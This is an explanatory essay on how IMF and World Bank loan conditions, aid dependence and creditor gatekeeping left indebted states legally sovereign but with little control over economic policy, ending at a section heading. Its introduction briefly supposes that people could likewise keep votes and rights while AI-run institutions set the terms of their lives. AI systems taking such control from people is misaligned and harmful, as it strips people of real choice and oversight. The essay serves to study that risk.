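# Aid dependence and structural adjustment: how states kept legal sovereignty but lost control of economic policy, and whether people could lose control to AI in the same way

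## Legal sovereignty and control over policy

During the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of indebted states, most of them in Africa, ran their economies under agreements with the International Monetary Fund (the Fund) and the World Bank (the Bank). All of these states remained legally independent. Each had a seat at the United Nations, and only its own government could sign a loan agreement on its behalf. But the agreements covered matters that most people would consider a government's own business. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) lists conditions on exchange rates, trade policy, the number of government employees, the indexation of salaries, and excise taxes on beer and cigarettes. A government could therefore be fully sovereign in law without choosing the value of its currency, its tariffs or the size of its payroll. Scholars disagree about how much control these governments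 lost, partly because many of them signed conditions and then did not carry them out.

People might end up in a similar position to those governments if AI-run institutions (firms, agencies and other bodies in which AI systems make the main decisions) set the terms on which they live. They might keep their votes, property and legal rights but have few real choices left.

### Recognition and freedom from outside authority

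Krasner distinguishes four things that people call sovereignty. International legal sovereignty means that other states recognize a territory as independent, equal in law and competent to make agreements. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the jurist Emmerich de Vattel, means that a state excludes outside authority from its internal affairs. Domestic sovereignty means that a government's authority is accepted and effective at home. Interdependence sovereignty means that a government can control what crosses its borders. A state can have one of these without the others. Zaire was still recognized in the 1990s although its government controlled very little. The states of eastern Europe were also recognized during the Cold War, although the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic institutions.

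Legal sovereignty is a state's recognised status as independent and legally equal to other states, including the sole right to make its own laws and sign its own agreements. Policy control is the practical ability to choose policies and carry them out.

Krasner argues that loan conditions can breach a state's Vattelian sovereignty, its freedom from outside authority, while leaving its legal sovereignty untouched. Legal sovereignty includes the right to make contracts, so it is compatible with any agreement a state enters without coercion. A government that promises a lender it will shrink its payroll is using its legal sovereignty to give up some of its Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner classes such loans as contracts, in which both sides expect to gain and each keeps its promise only if the other does. Williams (2000), in *Aid and sovereignty*, thinks this is a naive description of dealings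 between the poorest countries and their lenders. He argues that the substance of sovereignty had almost disappeared in those countries, whatever their governments had signed.

Bargains of this kind are much older than the Fund. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, close to default, put its salt and tobacco monopolies and several taxes under the control of its creditors, whose administration had more than eight thousand employees by 1912. Greece, bankrupt after its war with Turkey in 1897, accepted a commission of the great powers with absolute control over enough revenue, including the customs of Piraeus, to pay its foreign debt and war indemnity. One member of the Greek parliament argued that this suspended the country's independence, yet Greece remained a recognised state throughout. The Fund and the Bank relied on promises that the borrowing government had to carry out itself, rather than collecting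 taxes directly, which makes their influence harder to see and much harder to measure.

A government can also lack control over policy without any foreign involvement, because it cannot collect taxes or has run out of money. The political scientist Robert Jackson used the term "quasi-states" for countries, many of them former colonies, that others recognised as sovereign although their governments lacked the means to run their own affairs. Any claim that lenders took control away has to account for these other causes.

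In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King define policy space as a government's ability to choose the instruments it uses to tackle its economic problems, free from coercive conditions. They concede that a country in trouble has limited room to begin with, and they ask who chooses the remedy. A government that must close a deficit but may decide how keeps some policy space. It has less if the loan requires a higher value-added tax or the sale of natural resources. This test is a workable way to separate the limits that an empty treasury would impose on any government from the limits that a lender adds.

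### What the Fund and the Bank are

The 1944 Bretton Woods conference in the United States created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The Bank lends for development, and the Fund lends to member countries that are short of foreign currency.

A poor country pays for imported fuel, medicine and machine parts in dollars or another currency that foreigners accept, and it usually owes its foreign debts in the same currencies. It gets dollars from exports, loans, investment and aid. When more dollars flow out than in, the central bank covers the gap from its reserves. When the reserves run low, the country has a balance-of-payments crisis. Importers cannot get dollars, a black market in currency opens, and the government starts to miss debt payments. It cannot print the money it needs, because it can print only its own currency. A loan from the International Monetary Fund gives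 the country time to import less and export more. One standard way to do both is to devalue the national currency by lowering its official price, which makes imports more expensive at home and exports cheaper abroad.

Rich countries once borrowed from the IMF too. In *The changing nature of IMF conditionality*, Polak (1991), who spent nearly four decades at the institution, many of them as its director of research, recalls that the main industrial countries accounted for over half the use of its resources in its first two decades. Britain and Italy concluded major arrangements as late as 1977. Later the rich countries could borrow elsewhere, and the membership split into countries that borrowed from the IMF and countries that did not. The countries with the most say over loan conditions were now in the second group and no longer expected to be subject to those conditions. Polak observes that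 borrowers then had an overwhelming interest in easier access to credit, while the other members had an equally strong interest in tighter access.

They had the most say because members that contribute more money get more votes. Each of the Fund's 191 members appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, according to the IMF. The governors' votes depend on their countries' quotas, which are permanent contributions to the Fund. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that quotas mainly reflect a country's relative size in the world economy. A simple majority can approve a loan, so the United States cannot block an ordinary loan by its own votes alone. Major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes, and the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* notes that the United States holds enough to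 veto major policy decisions.

The Bank's main lending arm distributes votes in a similar way. The World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* lists the United States with 15.98 per cent of the votes in April 2026, Japan with 6.88, Ghana with 0.12 and Mozambique with 0.08. The 48 states of sub-Saharan Africa together hold roughly 5.6 per cent, less than Japan alone. Borrowers also held a small minority of the votes in the 1980s.

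Money from abroad comes as grants, which a country keeps, or as loans, which it must repay, normally with interest. Many loans to poor countries lie somewhere in between. The Fund's ordinary credits carried roughly market interest and fell due in three to five years, while the adjustment loans it offered low-income countries from 1986 carried only token interest and ran for up to ten. Aid statistics count such cheap loans together with grants, but the difference still matters for policy control. A donor can refuse further grants, but the country owes nothing for those it has already received. If a country has borrowed in foreign currency and its exports have not recovered by the time the loan falls due, it may have to borrow again under new conditions.

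### The early rule of neutrality

The founders of the International Monetary Fund disagreed about how much say it should have over borrowers' policies. The United States, which expected to contribute the most money, wanted the Fund to have wide policing powers, but likely borrowers, including Britain, did not. Zormelo, in *Is Aid Conditionality Consistent with National Sovereignty?* (1996), reports that every state in the negotiations except the United States favoured limits on the Fund's power to scrutinise its members' policies. The original articles therefore gave the Fund no explicit power to set policy conditions, though they required "adequate safeguards" for the use of its money.

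The Fund's first credits, starting with France in March 1947, had no conditions except a repayment schedule. The United States wanted policy conditions too. According to Krasner, it then blocked virtually all the Fund's activity for several years, until the Fund's directors accepted conditionality in principle in 1950. Conditionality means making loans, aid or debt relief depend on policies that the borrower must adopt. The first arrangement with policy conditions was for Peru in 1954, according to the IMF's *Lending for Adjustment and Growth*, a chapter of its official history.

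Even when it set conditions, the Fund kept to a limit that Kentikelenis and colleagues call the doctrine of economic neutrality. If the Fund and a government agreed to cut the budget deficit by 100 million dollars, for example, the Fund would let the government choose whether to tax beer, drop a fuel subsidy or buy fewer tanks. Polak writes that the Fund prided itself on this. Choosing between taxes and cuts means ranking social and political priorities, and the Fund wanted to avoid such judgments. In its 1979 guidelines, the Fund still promised "due regard" for members' domestic social and political objectives. The guidelines also normally limited the targets on which payment depended to broad economic totals and to what the Fund's own articles required.

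This neutrality was real but never complete. The 1954 arrangement with Peru depended on how the authorities intervened in the foreign exchange market, and for the Fund's first four decades the standard package included devaluation, smaller deficits and tighter money. A government that lost its say over the exchange rate in 1985 was therefore subject to a long-standing kind of condition, while demands to sell state companies or open up trade were a newer intrusion.

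The World Bank's restraint had a different basis. Its *IBRD Articles of Agreement* forbid the Bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" and make only economic considerations relevant. Williams reads the articles as a general guarantee of non-intervention in internal affairs, and the Bank's early conduct fits that reading. It saw itself as a neutral expert. Eugene Black, its president from 1949 to 1962, said that the economist's job was to make politicians and civil servants aware of the economic consequences of their decisions. The Bank expected governments to take the lead in finding projects, such as a road or a dam, which it would then consider funding.

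The clause is worded more narrowly than Williams suggests, though. Tariffs and food prices are economic matters, and the clause does not put them off limits. The Bank seems to have avoided them largely because of a theory of growth. Until the 1970s, as Williams explains, the dominant view was that development came from investment, technology, education and health, and that a country's wider economic policies were not decisive. When that view changed, the clause did little to protect borrowers. Even insiders were unsure what it prohibited. In June 1995 several of the Bank's directors observed that its documents increasingly contained political judgments about borrowing countries and asked the general counsel for a legal opinion, which appeared as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003).

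### Structural adjustment

Structural adjustment is lending by the Fund and the Bank in return for changes such as privatisation, freer trade and fewer price controls. The Bank adopted it at the end of the 1970s. It had made similar loans before, in India and several African countries, but regarded them as exceptions. After 1986, adjustment loans made up more than a quarter of its lending. The Fund moved more gradually. It already gave some attention to the structure of the borrower's economy through a lending facility it created in 1974. In 1986 it opened a Structural Adjustment Facility for low-income countries, followed soon after by a larger and more demanding version.

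In Williams's description, a typical adjustment loan might require a government to devalue its currency, cut tariffs, remove import quotas, free the prices of food and energy, sell or reorganise state companies, and close its marketing boards, the state agencies that bought farmers' crops. A loan for a road had generally required none of these changes. The Bank had come to believe that roads and dams would not pay off in an economy with the wrong policies, so the policies had to change first.

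The Fund gave up neutrality partly for practical reasons. Governments had learned to meet a deficit target by leaving bills unpaid, collecting taxes early or cutting public wages to levels that could not last. Two deficit-cutting packages of the same size could also affect growth very differently. The Fund therefore began to ask which taxes and spending cuts a government planned. Polak judged in 1991 that the Fund's conditions had changed more radically in fiscal policy than in any other area.

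Borrowing states kept the legal forms of sovereignty throughout. Ministers still signed letters agreeing to each Bank project, the Bank still described its decisions as the outcome of discussion with the borrower, and developing countries were the most outspoken defenders of state sovereignty within the Bank. The term "structural adjustment" has since fallen out of favour. In 2014 Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, said the Fund no longer did structural adjustment. But Kentikelenis and colleagues, who collected the conditions in the Fund's loan agreements from 1985 to 2014, found little evidence of a fundamental change.

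A government with ample reserves could have refused such a loan, but after the debt crisis began in 1982, more and more governments had few reserves and almost no other lenders.

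## How governments came to depend on loans and aid

In 1970 the countries of sub-Saharan Africa owed foreign lenders very little. Simson (2025), in *Africa's Lost Decades, 1974-1994*, puts their external debt at 6 billion dollars in that year, 42 billion in 1980 and 150 billion in 1990. Greene (1992), in *The Sub-Saharan African Debt Problem*, puts the 1990 figure higher, at 171 billion. By either estimate, the debt more than tripled during the 1980s. The people who had to repay it were getting poorer, with output per person in the region falling by 23 per cent between 1975 and 1994, according to Simson.

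### Borrowing in the 1970s

Both falling and rising export earnings led governments to borrow. Zambia depended on copper exports. The copper price peaked in 1974 and then fell for years, and the government borrowed, including from the International Monetary Fund in 1978, to keep paying for imports. Zambia's foreign debt almost quadrupled between 1970 and 1980. Nigeria's debt grew fastest between 1976 and 1981, while high oil prices were raising its revenue. The government spent the money on running costs, seaports, airports and energy. Côte d'Ivoire borrowed during the cocoa boom of the late 1970s to build up sugar, palm oil and hydroelectric power.

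These decisions seemed more reasonable at the time than they do in hindsight. Borrowing through a bad year makes sense if the price recovers, and a country with rising exports looks like a good risk to lenders. Credit was also cheap, with short-term loans in the early 1970s costing almost nothing after inflation. According to the IMF's *Debt and painful reforms (1982–89)*, oil exporters deposited their new earnings in Western banks, which lent the money to developing countries. Latin America's debt rose from 29 billion dollars at the end of 1970 to 327 billion in 1982, according to Federal Reserve History's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*.

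In Africa, the banks lent mainly to a few richer countries, such as Nigeria, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Most of the region's loans came from other governments and from international institutions. Even so, the terms got harder. Loans with very low interest and long repayment periods fell from over half of the whole continent's debt in 1971 to 38 per cent in 1980, according to UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development.

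### Oil, interest rates and the end of bank lending

Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, and the aftermath of the second rise did more damage. The net cost of oil to developing countries that imported it rose from 15 per cent of their export earnings in 1978 to nearly 23 per cent in 1980, according to *The Crisis Erupts*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. Many of these countries borrowed from banks to cover the difference.

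Then the loans became expensive. Paul Volcker, the new head of the American central bank, set out to stop inflation, and short-term interest rates in the United States rose from 9.5 per cent in August 1979 to more than 16 per cent in May 1981. The interest rates on much of the debt moved with American rates, so governments paid more on money they had borrowed years before.

The prices of the borrowing countries' exports were falling at the same time. When the price of coffee falls, a country that earns its dollars by selling coffee must sell more of it to repay the same dollar debt. Adjusted for changes in export prices, the average real interest rate for developing countries that imported capital rose from minus 5.3 per cent in 1978–80 to plus 17.8 per cent in 1981–82. A debt worth 100 sacks of coffee would have shrunk to about 95 sacks over a year at the first rate and grown to about 118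 at the second. Recession in the rich countries also made it harder to export more, and the volume of goods they bought from developing countries fell by 8.6 per cent a year in 1981–82.

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not repay the principal on its bank loans or replace them with new ones. The nine largest American banks had lent Latin America 176 per cent of their own capital, so a general default could have ruined them. Banks everywhere tried to withdraw. The IMF urged them to keep lending to countries that adopted suitable policies, and to rely on it to insist on those policies. The IMF's history describes this advice as the basis of the strategy for the rest of the decade. So after 1982 the remaining private lending also tended to depend on an agreement with the IMF.

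Most African countries had never had much access to bank loans, so they suffered more from the loss of cheap official credit with few conditions. Between 1977 and early 1981, the IMF's Trust Fund used profits from gold sales to lend to 55 low-income countries at 0.5 per cent interest. A borrower had only to show that it needed the money and was making a reasonable effort to fix the problem. In April 1980 the developing countries' joint committee asked for the Trust Fund to continue. But according to the IMF's history, most of these countries' representatives on its board doubted that anyone would put up new money for loans with so few conditions, and the scheme lapsed. When the IMF resumed cheap lending in 1986, it made structural adjustment a condition of the loans.

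### Outside shocks and domestic mismanagement

In 1979, African finance ministers asked the World Bank to study the continent's problems. The resulting study, *Accelerated Development in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Berg, Amoako and colleagues, 1981), usually called the Berg report, put much of the blame on African governments. According to Stein's summary in *Africa and the making of adjustment*, the report argued that state control of trade, exchange rates and prices had penalised exporters and farmers.

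Ghana, for example, lost dollars from cocoa because the government kept the official price of the cedi too high. Cocoa sold abroad for dollars, but farmers were paid in cedis, and they received too few for each dollar of cocoa. By the early 1970s, Simson writes, farmers had less reason to grow cocoa, and people near the border smuggled it to Côte d'Ivoire and Togo, where it sold for considerably more.

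In the same year as the Berg report, the political scientist Robert Bates offered an explanation for why governments persisted with such policies. According to *World Systemic and Regional Aspects*, an essay in the New Left Review, he argued that officials used economic controls inherited from colonial rule to benefit people in the cities and, above all, themselves. Krumm, an economist at the Bank, argues in *The external debt of sub-Saharan Africa* that governments also made more ordinary mistakes: they overreacted to price rises that were probably temporary, committed themselves to spending they could not easily cut, and let the supply of foreign money determine what they invested in.

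The rival account starts from the world economy. Geda (2002), in *Debt Issues in Africa*, lists the usual causes of Africa's debt problem: the two oil shocks, easy bank credit, recession in the industrial countries, falling commodity prices and higher real interest rates, along with the spending of African governments when prices were high. He argues that even cancelling all the debt would not end the problem, because its structural causes would remain. The most obvious is that most countries depended on one or two raw materials with unstable prices. Stein complains that the Berg report almost entirely ignored such weaknesses.

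Simson points out that the lenders had a stake in this argument. If the Fund's economists had concluded that a government could do nothing to raise its exports, they could not in good faith have gone on lending to it. Creditors would have had to write off the debt, which Western governments did not want to do. The lenders' stake is a reason to check the diagnosis against other evidence, though it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

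That evidence is mixed. If overvalued currencies were the main problem, the former French colonies that shared a currency pegged to the franc should have done better than many English-speaking countries, whose currencies were more overvalued in the 1980s. Yet between 1974 and 1994, output per person shrank by 2 per cent a year in Côte d'Ivoire, which used the shared currency, and by 1.2 per cent in Ghana, which didn't. But most other regions recovered from the slowdown of the 1970s within a few years, so the shocks alone can't explain Africa's two decades of poor growth. Botswana grew by 6.6 per cent a year throughout. Many writers credit its good government, but it also sold diamonds, whose price held up because one company, De Beers, controlled so much of the world's supply.

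The shocks probably set off the crisis, and domestic policy probably made it worse in many countries, though how much worse remains unsettled. Many governments were already short of dollars when structural adjustment began, which limited their choices. The lenders' conditions did not cause this shortage, though some of the lenders had contributed to it with earlier loans.

### From debt to aid dependence

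According to UNIDO, debt payments for the whole continent rose from 5.5 billion dollars in 1978 to 13.3 billion in 1982. Falling exports also cut the revenue governments used to pay their staff, and aid increasingly filled the gap.

According to Williams, aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from 3.4 per cent of national income in 1980 to 16.3 per cent in 1994. The World Bank calls a country highly aid-dependent when aid exceeds 10 per cent of its national income. Fourteen countries met that definition in 1980 and 34 in 1994, most of them in Africa. In thirteen, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Malawi, aid exceeded a quarter of national income. Part of the increase may be due to devaluation, since many African countries devalued their currencies in these years. Devaluation shrinks a country's income in dollars, so the ratio of aid to income can rise even when aid does not.

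Budgets show the dependence more directly. Williams writes that donors paid 85 per cent of Malawi's health budget in 1990, but he cites a 1989 report, so the figure may be a forecast. According to an internal Bank paper from April 1992, aid had become central to "the continued functioning of governments" in the most dependent countries, where it paid for most public investment and a significant part of everyday spending. Aid dependence differs from simply receiving a lot of aid because the government needs the money to keep existing services running. If it loses the aid that funds its clinics, it has to close them or find the wages elsewhere, whereas losing the aid for a new dam only means that the dam isn't built.

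Some of the new money only replaced old loans. Stein reports that the Bank lent African countries 4.7 billion dollars between 1984 and 1987, while the Fund collected 3.22 billion more from them than it lent.

### How gatekeeping works

Gatekeeping means that donors and creditors wait for a government to reach an agreement with the Fund or the Bank before they provide money or debt relief. For debts owed to other governments, the gatekeeper is the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates jointly with one debtor at a time. The Paris Club has no legal status, but this sequence is fairly clear from its own statement of its rules.

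A government that cannot meet its payments asks the Paris Club to postpone or reduce them. The Club negotiates only with countries that have a current programme with the Fund, so the government has to go to the Fund first. The Club's guidelines suggest that the government apply for relief once its talks with the Fund are well advanced. The Club bases the size of the relief on the programme's estimate of the financing gap, which is the amount the country will still be short after its expected earnings and loans. If the relief runs for more than about a year, the Club usually divides it into phases, and later phases take effect only after the Fund has approved its reviews of the programme. The debtor must also seek terms at least as favourable from its other creditors, so its agreement with the Fund affects almost everything it owes abroad.

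New loans and aid also came to depend on agreements with the Fund. The Bank's articles allowed loans for general programmes, as opposed to projects, only in exceptional cases. When structural adjustment began, Stein writes, senior staff persuaded the Bank's board to define these cases as countries with Fund programmes. Individual governments soon required a Fund agreement for their aid too, as the Bank organised and chaired the yearly meetings where donors made their pledges. Williams cites an estimate that the Bank controlled access to 75 per cent of aid to sub-Saharan Africa.

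Hungary's case shows how much depended on the Fund's judgment. In March 1982 Hungary had almost no foreign currency left and was not yet a member of the Fund. It asked the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, for an emergency loan, but had no gold to offer as security. The bank's president telephoned Jacques de Larosière, the Fund's managing director, who said he fully expected Hungary to qualify for credit within months. The bank lent Hungary 210 million dollars in two loans.

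Romania had a Fund loan, but the Fund had suspended payments because the country was behind on its debts. Creditor governments signalled that they would reschedule those debts as soon as the Fund resumed payments. De Larosière told his board that he needed the creditors' assurance before payments could resume. So the Fund sometimes waited for creditors while they waited for the Fund, and a debtor could be left with neither the loan payments nor the rescheduling.

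Creditors had good reasons to wait. Stanley Fischer, a former senior official of the Fund, argues in *The Paris Club at Fifty* that by adopting the Fund's conditions, the Club gained the use of professionals who knew how to design and monitor a programme. Less flattering explanations are that officials who give aid to a country with a Fund programme can point to the programme if the money disappears, and that a donor may hope the Fund will open markets to its companies. The practice has continued since the debt crisis. The G20's *Template MoU Common Framework* (2026), a model agreement for relief on government debts, still requires the terms to fit a Fund-supported programme.

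### What refusal costs

Loans from the IMF were usually a very small part of what low-income countries owed, according to the Fund's history.

A hypothetical government spends 100 a year, with 60 from taxes and 40 from aid, including a loan of 5 from the Fund. If three quarters of the aid depends on a Fund agreement, the government loses 30 by refusing one, six times the value of the Fund's loan. It must then cut spending by 30 per cent or raise taxes by half. It also can no longer get Paris Club debt relief, so it may have to use more of its tax revenue to repay foreign creditors.

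The example assumes that donors stay away. Stubbs, Kentikelenis and King tested this in *Catalyzing Aid?* (2016), with data on 136 countries from 1986 to 2009. They compared the aid that donors promised to countries with and without Fund programmes, allowing for income, growth, democracy, war and other differences. Donors promised countries with a programme about 17 per cent more aid in total and 70 per cent more debt relief. The United States, which has the most votes in the Fund, promised 29 per cent more aid. Donors with few votes generally responded less or not at all, and aid for health and education did not change.

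An increase of 17 per cent is much less than the 75 per cent estimate suggests. In the invented budget, it would mean that refusal costs the government about 6 of its 40 in aid, not 30. Some of the difference comes from what each number measures. Williams's estimate is the share of aid over which the Bank had some influence in the most dependent region of the world, and he does not explain the method behind it. Stubbs and colleagues averaged over many countries that needed little aid. They also counted promised aid rather than payments, so their figures can miss cases where a donor withholds the money later. In 2014, after Mali's president bought a 40-million-dollar jet without competitive bidding and the Fund expressed concern, the Bank halted a payment of 63 million to Mali and waited for the Fund to finish its review.

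Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because donors influence the Fund's lending and a country may get a programme because its allies already intend to help it. This is especially likely with debt relief, which the creditors and the Fund arrange together. The increase in total aid remained under a statistical method designed to deal with this problem. However, three earlier studies by Graham Bird and Dane Rowlands had found no convincing effect, and only their 2007 study of 48 low-income countries found a strong one.

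Gatekeeping therefore seems real but less complete than the invented budget implies. It was strongest for the most useful aid, general budget support, which a finance ministry can spend as it chooses. A Fund programme raised a country's chance of receiving this support by about 25 percentage points. A government that refused a programme might keep its foreign-funded clinics but be unable to pay its civil servants.

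### The end of the Cold War

Governments could once bargain with their political allegiance as well as their economic policies. Fraser (2006), in *Aid-Recipient Sovereignty in Global Governance*, treats aid as a negotiation in which a recipient's strength depends on how much the donor needs its friendship, whether the recipient can get money elsewhere and how much it already owes. While the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies, donors needed the friendship of many poor countries, which could also get money elsewhere. A recipient that might change sides could expect some patience from donors. President Kennedy said openly in 1961 that aid gave the United States "a position of influence and control around the world" and kept countries out of the communist bloc.

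After Bolivia's revolution of 1952, the United States gave it more aid per person than any other country received between 1953 and 1961, at first to keep the new government from turning to the Soviet Union. The United States then used its position as donor to win compensation for nationalised companies and a new oil law, written by lawyers paid from American aid. It also bought half of Bolivia's tin, so Bolivia had little leverage of its own.

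Fraser dates the decline in bargaining power from 1980, almost a decade before the Cold War ended. The debt crisis explains much of this early decline, but the Soviet Union was also becoming a poor alternative to the West. It would once have lent Hungary the gold it needed as security, but by 1982 it had stopped giving such help, even to a member of its own bloc. Still, some studies that Simson cites found that Western governments softened the Fund's requirements for allies such as Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire.

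The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed what was left of the Soviet alternative to Western aid, and much of the West's reason to make exceptions. Threats to cut off aid became more believable once donors no longer had to worry about who would replace them. Donors had also lost respect for many of the governments they financed, which they now saw as a cause of their countries' poverty, and Williams notes that many donors began to demand progress towards democracy as well as economic reform. Aid continued, reaching 16.3 per cent of the region's income three years after the Soviet Union broke up, but governments that disliked the terms had almost no other source of money.

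## How loan conditions set economic policy

A government that borrows from the Fund negotiates a programme, which consists of a loan and the policies the government promises in return. Some promises are broad, such as a limit on total borrowing, while others are specific, such as the number of civil servants to dismiss. How much choice the government keeps depends on how specific its promises are and which ones the Fund enforces by withholding money.

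### The stages of a programme

Once a government has asked for a loan, the Fund sends a mission, a team of economists who meet officials from the finance ministry and the central bank. The team estimates how much foreign currency the country lacks, how much of the gap loans and aid could fill, and how much the country must close by spending and importing less or exporting more. *The IMF Approach to Economic Stabilization* (Mussa and Savastano, 2000) describes this calculation as iterative, with the economists revising their forecasts for growth, prices, the budget and the balance of payments until the figures are consistent. The government has its own forecasts, so the two sides negotiate partly over whose to use.

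The two sides put the outcome in a letter of intent, usually with a longer memorandum of economic and financial policies. Fund staff have often written the first draft. The finance minister and the governor of the central bank normally sign the letter and send it to the Fund's managing director, presenting the policies as their own government's plans. A Ukrainian commitment from 2014 to simplify business regulation begins "the government will adopt an action plan". On its website, the IMF likewise gives borrowers "primary responsibility for selecting, designing, and implementing policies". Nobody can tell from the letter whether that is true in a given case, because the minister signs it whether he wanted the policies or accepted them to get the loan.

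At this point the Fund announces a staff-level agreement, but only its executive board, whose members represent the Fund's member countries, can release the money. In October 2026, for example, the staff agreed with Pakistan on a review under its main loan, but Pakistan would get the roughly 1 billion dollars at stake only if the board approved (IMF, 2026). Before the board meets, the government may also have to complete prior actions, which are steps the Fund requires first, such as passing a law or raising a price.

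Sri Lanka's current programme shows how the later stages work. The country stopped paying most of its foreign creditors in 2022, and in March 2023 the IMF's board approved a 48-month loan of about 3 billion dollars. The Fund pays such loans in instalments, and before each one it reviews whether the government has kept its promises, usually every three or six months. In April 2026 Fund staff and the government agreed on the combined fifth and sixth reviews. According to Daily FT's *IMF completes EFF reviews, commends Sri Lanka, pushes reforms* (2026), board approval depended on energy prices that covered costs and on progress in restructuring the rest of the foreign debt. In mid-May the government still had several prior actions to complete, as the same newspaper reported in *IMF says Board to consider SL review within weeks, cites reform gains* (2026). The board then completed the reviews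 and released about 695 million dollars, according to the IMF (2026). That brought the total paid to about 2.4 billion dollars and left about the same amount as this latest payment still to come.

Much of the Fund's influence over a borrower comes from paying the loan in instalments. If Sri Lanka had received all 3 billion dollars in 2023, the Fund would have had little left to withhold when it wanted higher electricity prices in 2026.

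A government that misses a binding numerical target needs a waiver from the IMF's board to receive the payment. The board may grant one because the government has corrected the problem or because events have made the target unreasonable. In a 2002 paper, the IMF said that waivers sometimes indicate failure and sometimes successful adaptation.

Without a waiver, or if the programme has gone badly off course, the review stays open and the instalment does not arrive. A suspension may therefore look like a delay, but delays are common and many have other causes. In October 2026 the Fund scheduled talks on Ethiopia's sixth review for November and a board decision for early 2027, later than the 15 October milestone it had indicated earlier, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). A late review can hold up more than the Fund's own instalment, because other donors and creditors may also be waiting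 for the board's decision.

### How much choice each condition leaves

A quantitative condition is a numerical target, such as a ceiling on government borrowing or a minimum level of foreign reserves. A structural condition is a required change in laws or institutions, such as the sale of a state company. In theory, as Kentikelenis and colleagues explain, a quantitative condition sets only the goal, while a structural condition also sets how the government must reach it.

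Some quantitative conditions leave governments very little choice. Moldova's 2010–12 programme limited spending on public wages, so the government could choose only between fewer employees and lower pay. A ceiling on total borrowing would have let it raise taxes or cut any part of its budget. The programme also required it to eliminate at least 4,000 public posts in 2010, which left it to decide only which posts to cut.

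Structural conditions vary just as much. Kosovo had to privatise its state telecommunications company. Belarus had to set up a privatisation agency and prepare a plan, but it could decide what the plan contained. In 2007 the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office examined 1,306 structural conditions in 43 programmes to measure this variation. Kincaid reports in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018), the office's later update, that fewer than 5 per cent would bring about lasting change by themselves, as a privatisation or a civil service reform would. More than half, such as a single change to a controlled price, had limited effects. The rest, such as the announcement of a plan, had little or no effect of their own.

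This finding weakens any argument based on the number of conditions alone, but minor conditions can still reduce a government's control. A privatisation plan may be the first step towards a sale that a later review requires, and a small finance ministry has to spend its time on whatever the next review will cover.

The penalty for missing a condition also matters. Prior actions are the strictest kind, because the Fund's board does not meet until the government has completed them. Romania's 2010 programme included a 15 per cent pension cut and other changes to the pension system, but the constitutional court struck these measures down. According to Kentikelenis and colleagues, pension reform returned a few months later as a prior action and became law over the president's objections. Romania's parliament still had the right to reject the reform, but doing so would have delayed the Fund's money.

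Until 2009 the Fund also set structural performance criteria, and a government that missed one, even by a short delay, needed a waiver from the board. The Fund abolished these criteria that year but kept structural benchmarks. Missing a benchmark does not automatically stop a payment. The staff now judge whether the programme as a whole is on track and advise the board. Borrowers welcomed the change, though Kincaid found only limited evidence that it made governments more committed to their programmes. The new system is less strict, but a government may also find it harder to know in advance which failures will lead the Fund to withhold an instalment.

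The Fund has not enforced all its targets equally. Since the late 1990s many programmes have set a minimum for spending on health, education and other social policies, almost always as a non-binding condition. Kentikelenis and colleagues found that the African countries with the worst records on these minimums consistently met their budget targets, often by a wide margin. Some of these governments may have had little interest in social spending, or lacked the staff to spend the money. But a finance minister who knows that missing the budget target can stop a payment, and that missing the social spending minimum probably won't, has a clear reason to protect the budget first.

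### How the Fund calculates a borrowing ceiling

The ceiling on government borrowing comes partly from arithmetic and partly from judgement. The arithmetic starts with the combined balance sheet of a country's banks, including its central bank. The notes and deposits that the banks owe to the public make up the country's money. Against these the banks hold foreign reserves and loans to domestic borrowers, which economists call domestic credit. If one leaves aside smaller items such as the banks' own capital, the two sides must be equal. Over a year, therefore:

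growth in money = growth in foreign reserves + growth in domestic credit

In an invented example, the Fund's economists expect people and firms to want to hold 100 more units of money next year, because output and prices will rise. The country needs to add 20 to its reserves, so domestic credit may grow by 80. If private borrowers get 50 of that, the government may borrow 30 from the banks. The government expects a deficit of 90. Foreign loans and grants will cover 40 and the banks 30, so it must cut spending or raise taxes by the remaining 20.

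The equation is true however much the banks lend, so the case for a ceiling also depends on a claim about behaviour, which Polak built into a model at the Fund in 1957. If people want only 100 more in money and the banks lend 100 instead of 80, people spend the surplus, partly on imports. Importers buy the dollars they need from the central bank, which ends the year with no extra reserves, since 100 = 0 + 100. The Fund limits credit to prevent this loss of reserves. The argument is weaker when nobody can predict how much money people will want to hold, as often happens in a crisis.

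Almost every number in the calculation is open to negotiation. The forecast of 100 depends on expected growth, inflation and how much money people tend to hold. The reserve target of 20 depends on how much protection the country needs against a bad harvest or a fall in export prices. The 50 for private borrowers is a judgement about how much credit firms need, and the expected deficit of 90 is another forecast. The 40 of foreign finance depends on donors and creditors, many of whom are waiting for the Fund to act. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the required cut.

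| | First version | More demand for money | Lower reserve target | Less foreign finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in money | 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Growth in reserves | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Growth in domestic credit | 80 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Credit to private borrowers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bank loans to the government | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Foreign finance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Largest deficit allowed | 70 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
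| Cut from a deficit of 90 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If a government persuades the mission to raise its forecast of money demand by a tenth, it has to make only half the cut. If donors promise 20 less than expected, the cut doubles. A finance ministry with good economists and statistics can therefore gain some control over policy in a negotiation that looks purely technical, while a ministry without them has to work with the mission's figures.

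A structural condition can then limit how the government finds the 20. If the programme also requires electricity prices to cover costs, the government can no longer keep the electricity subsidy and cut something else instead.

### From budgets to privatisation and labour law

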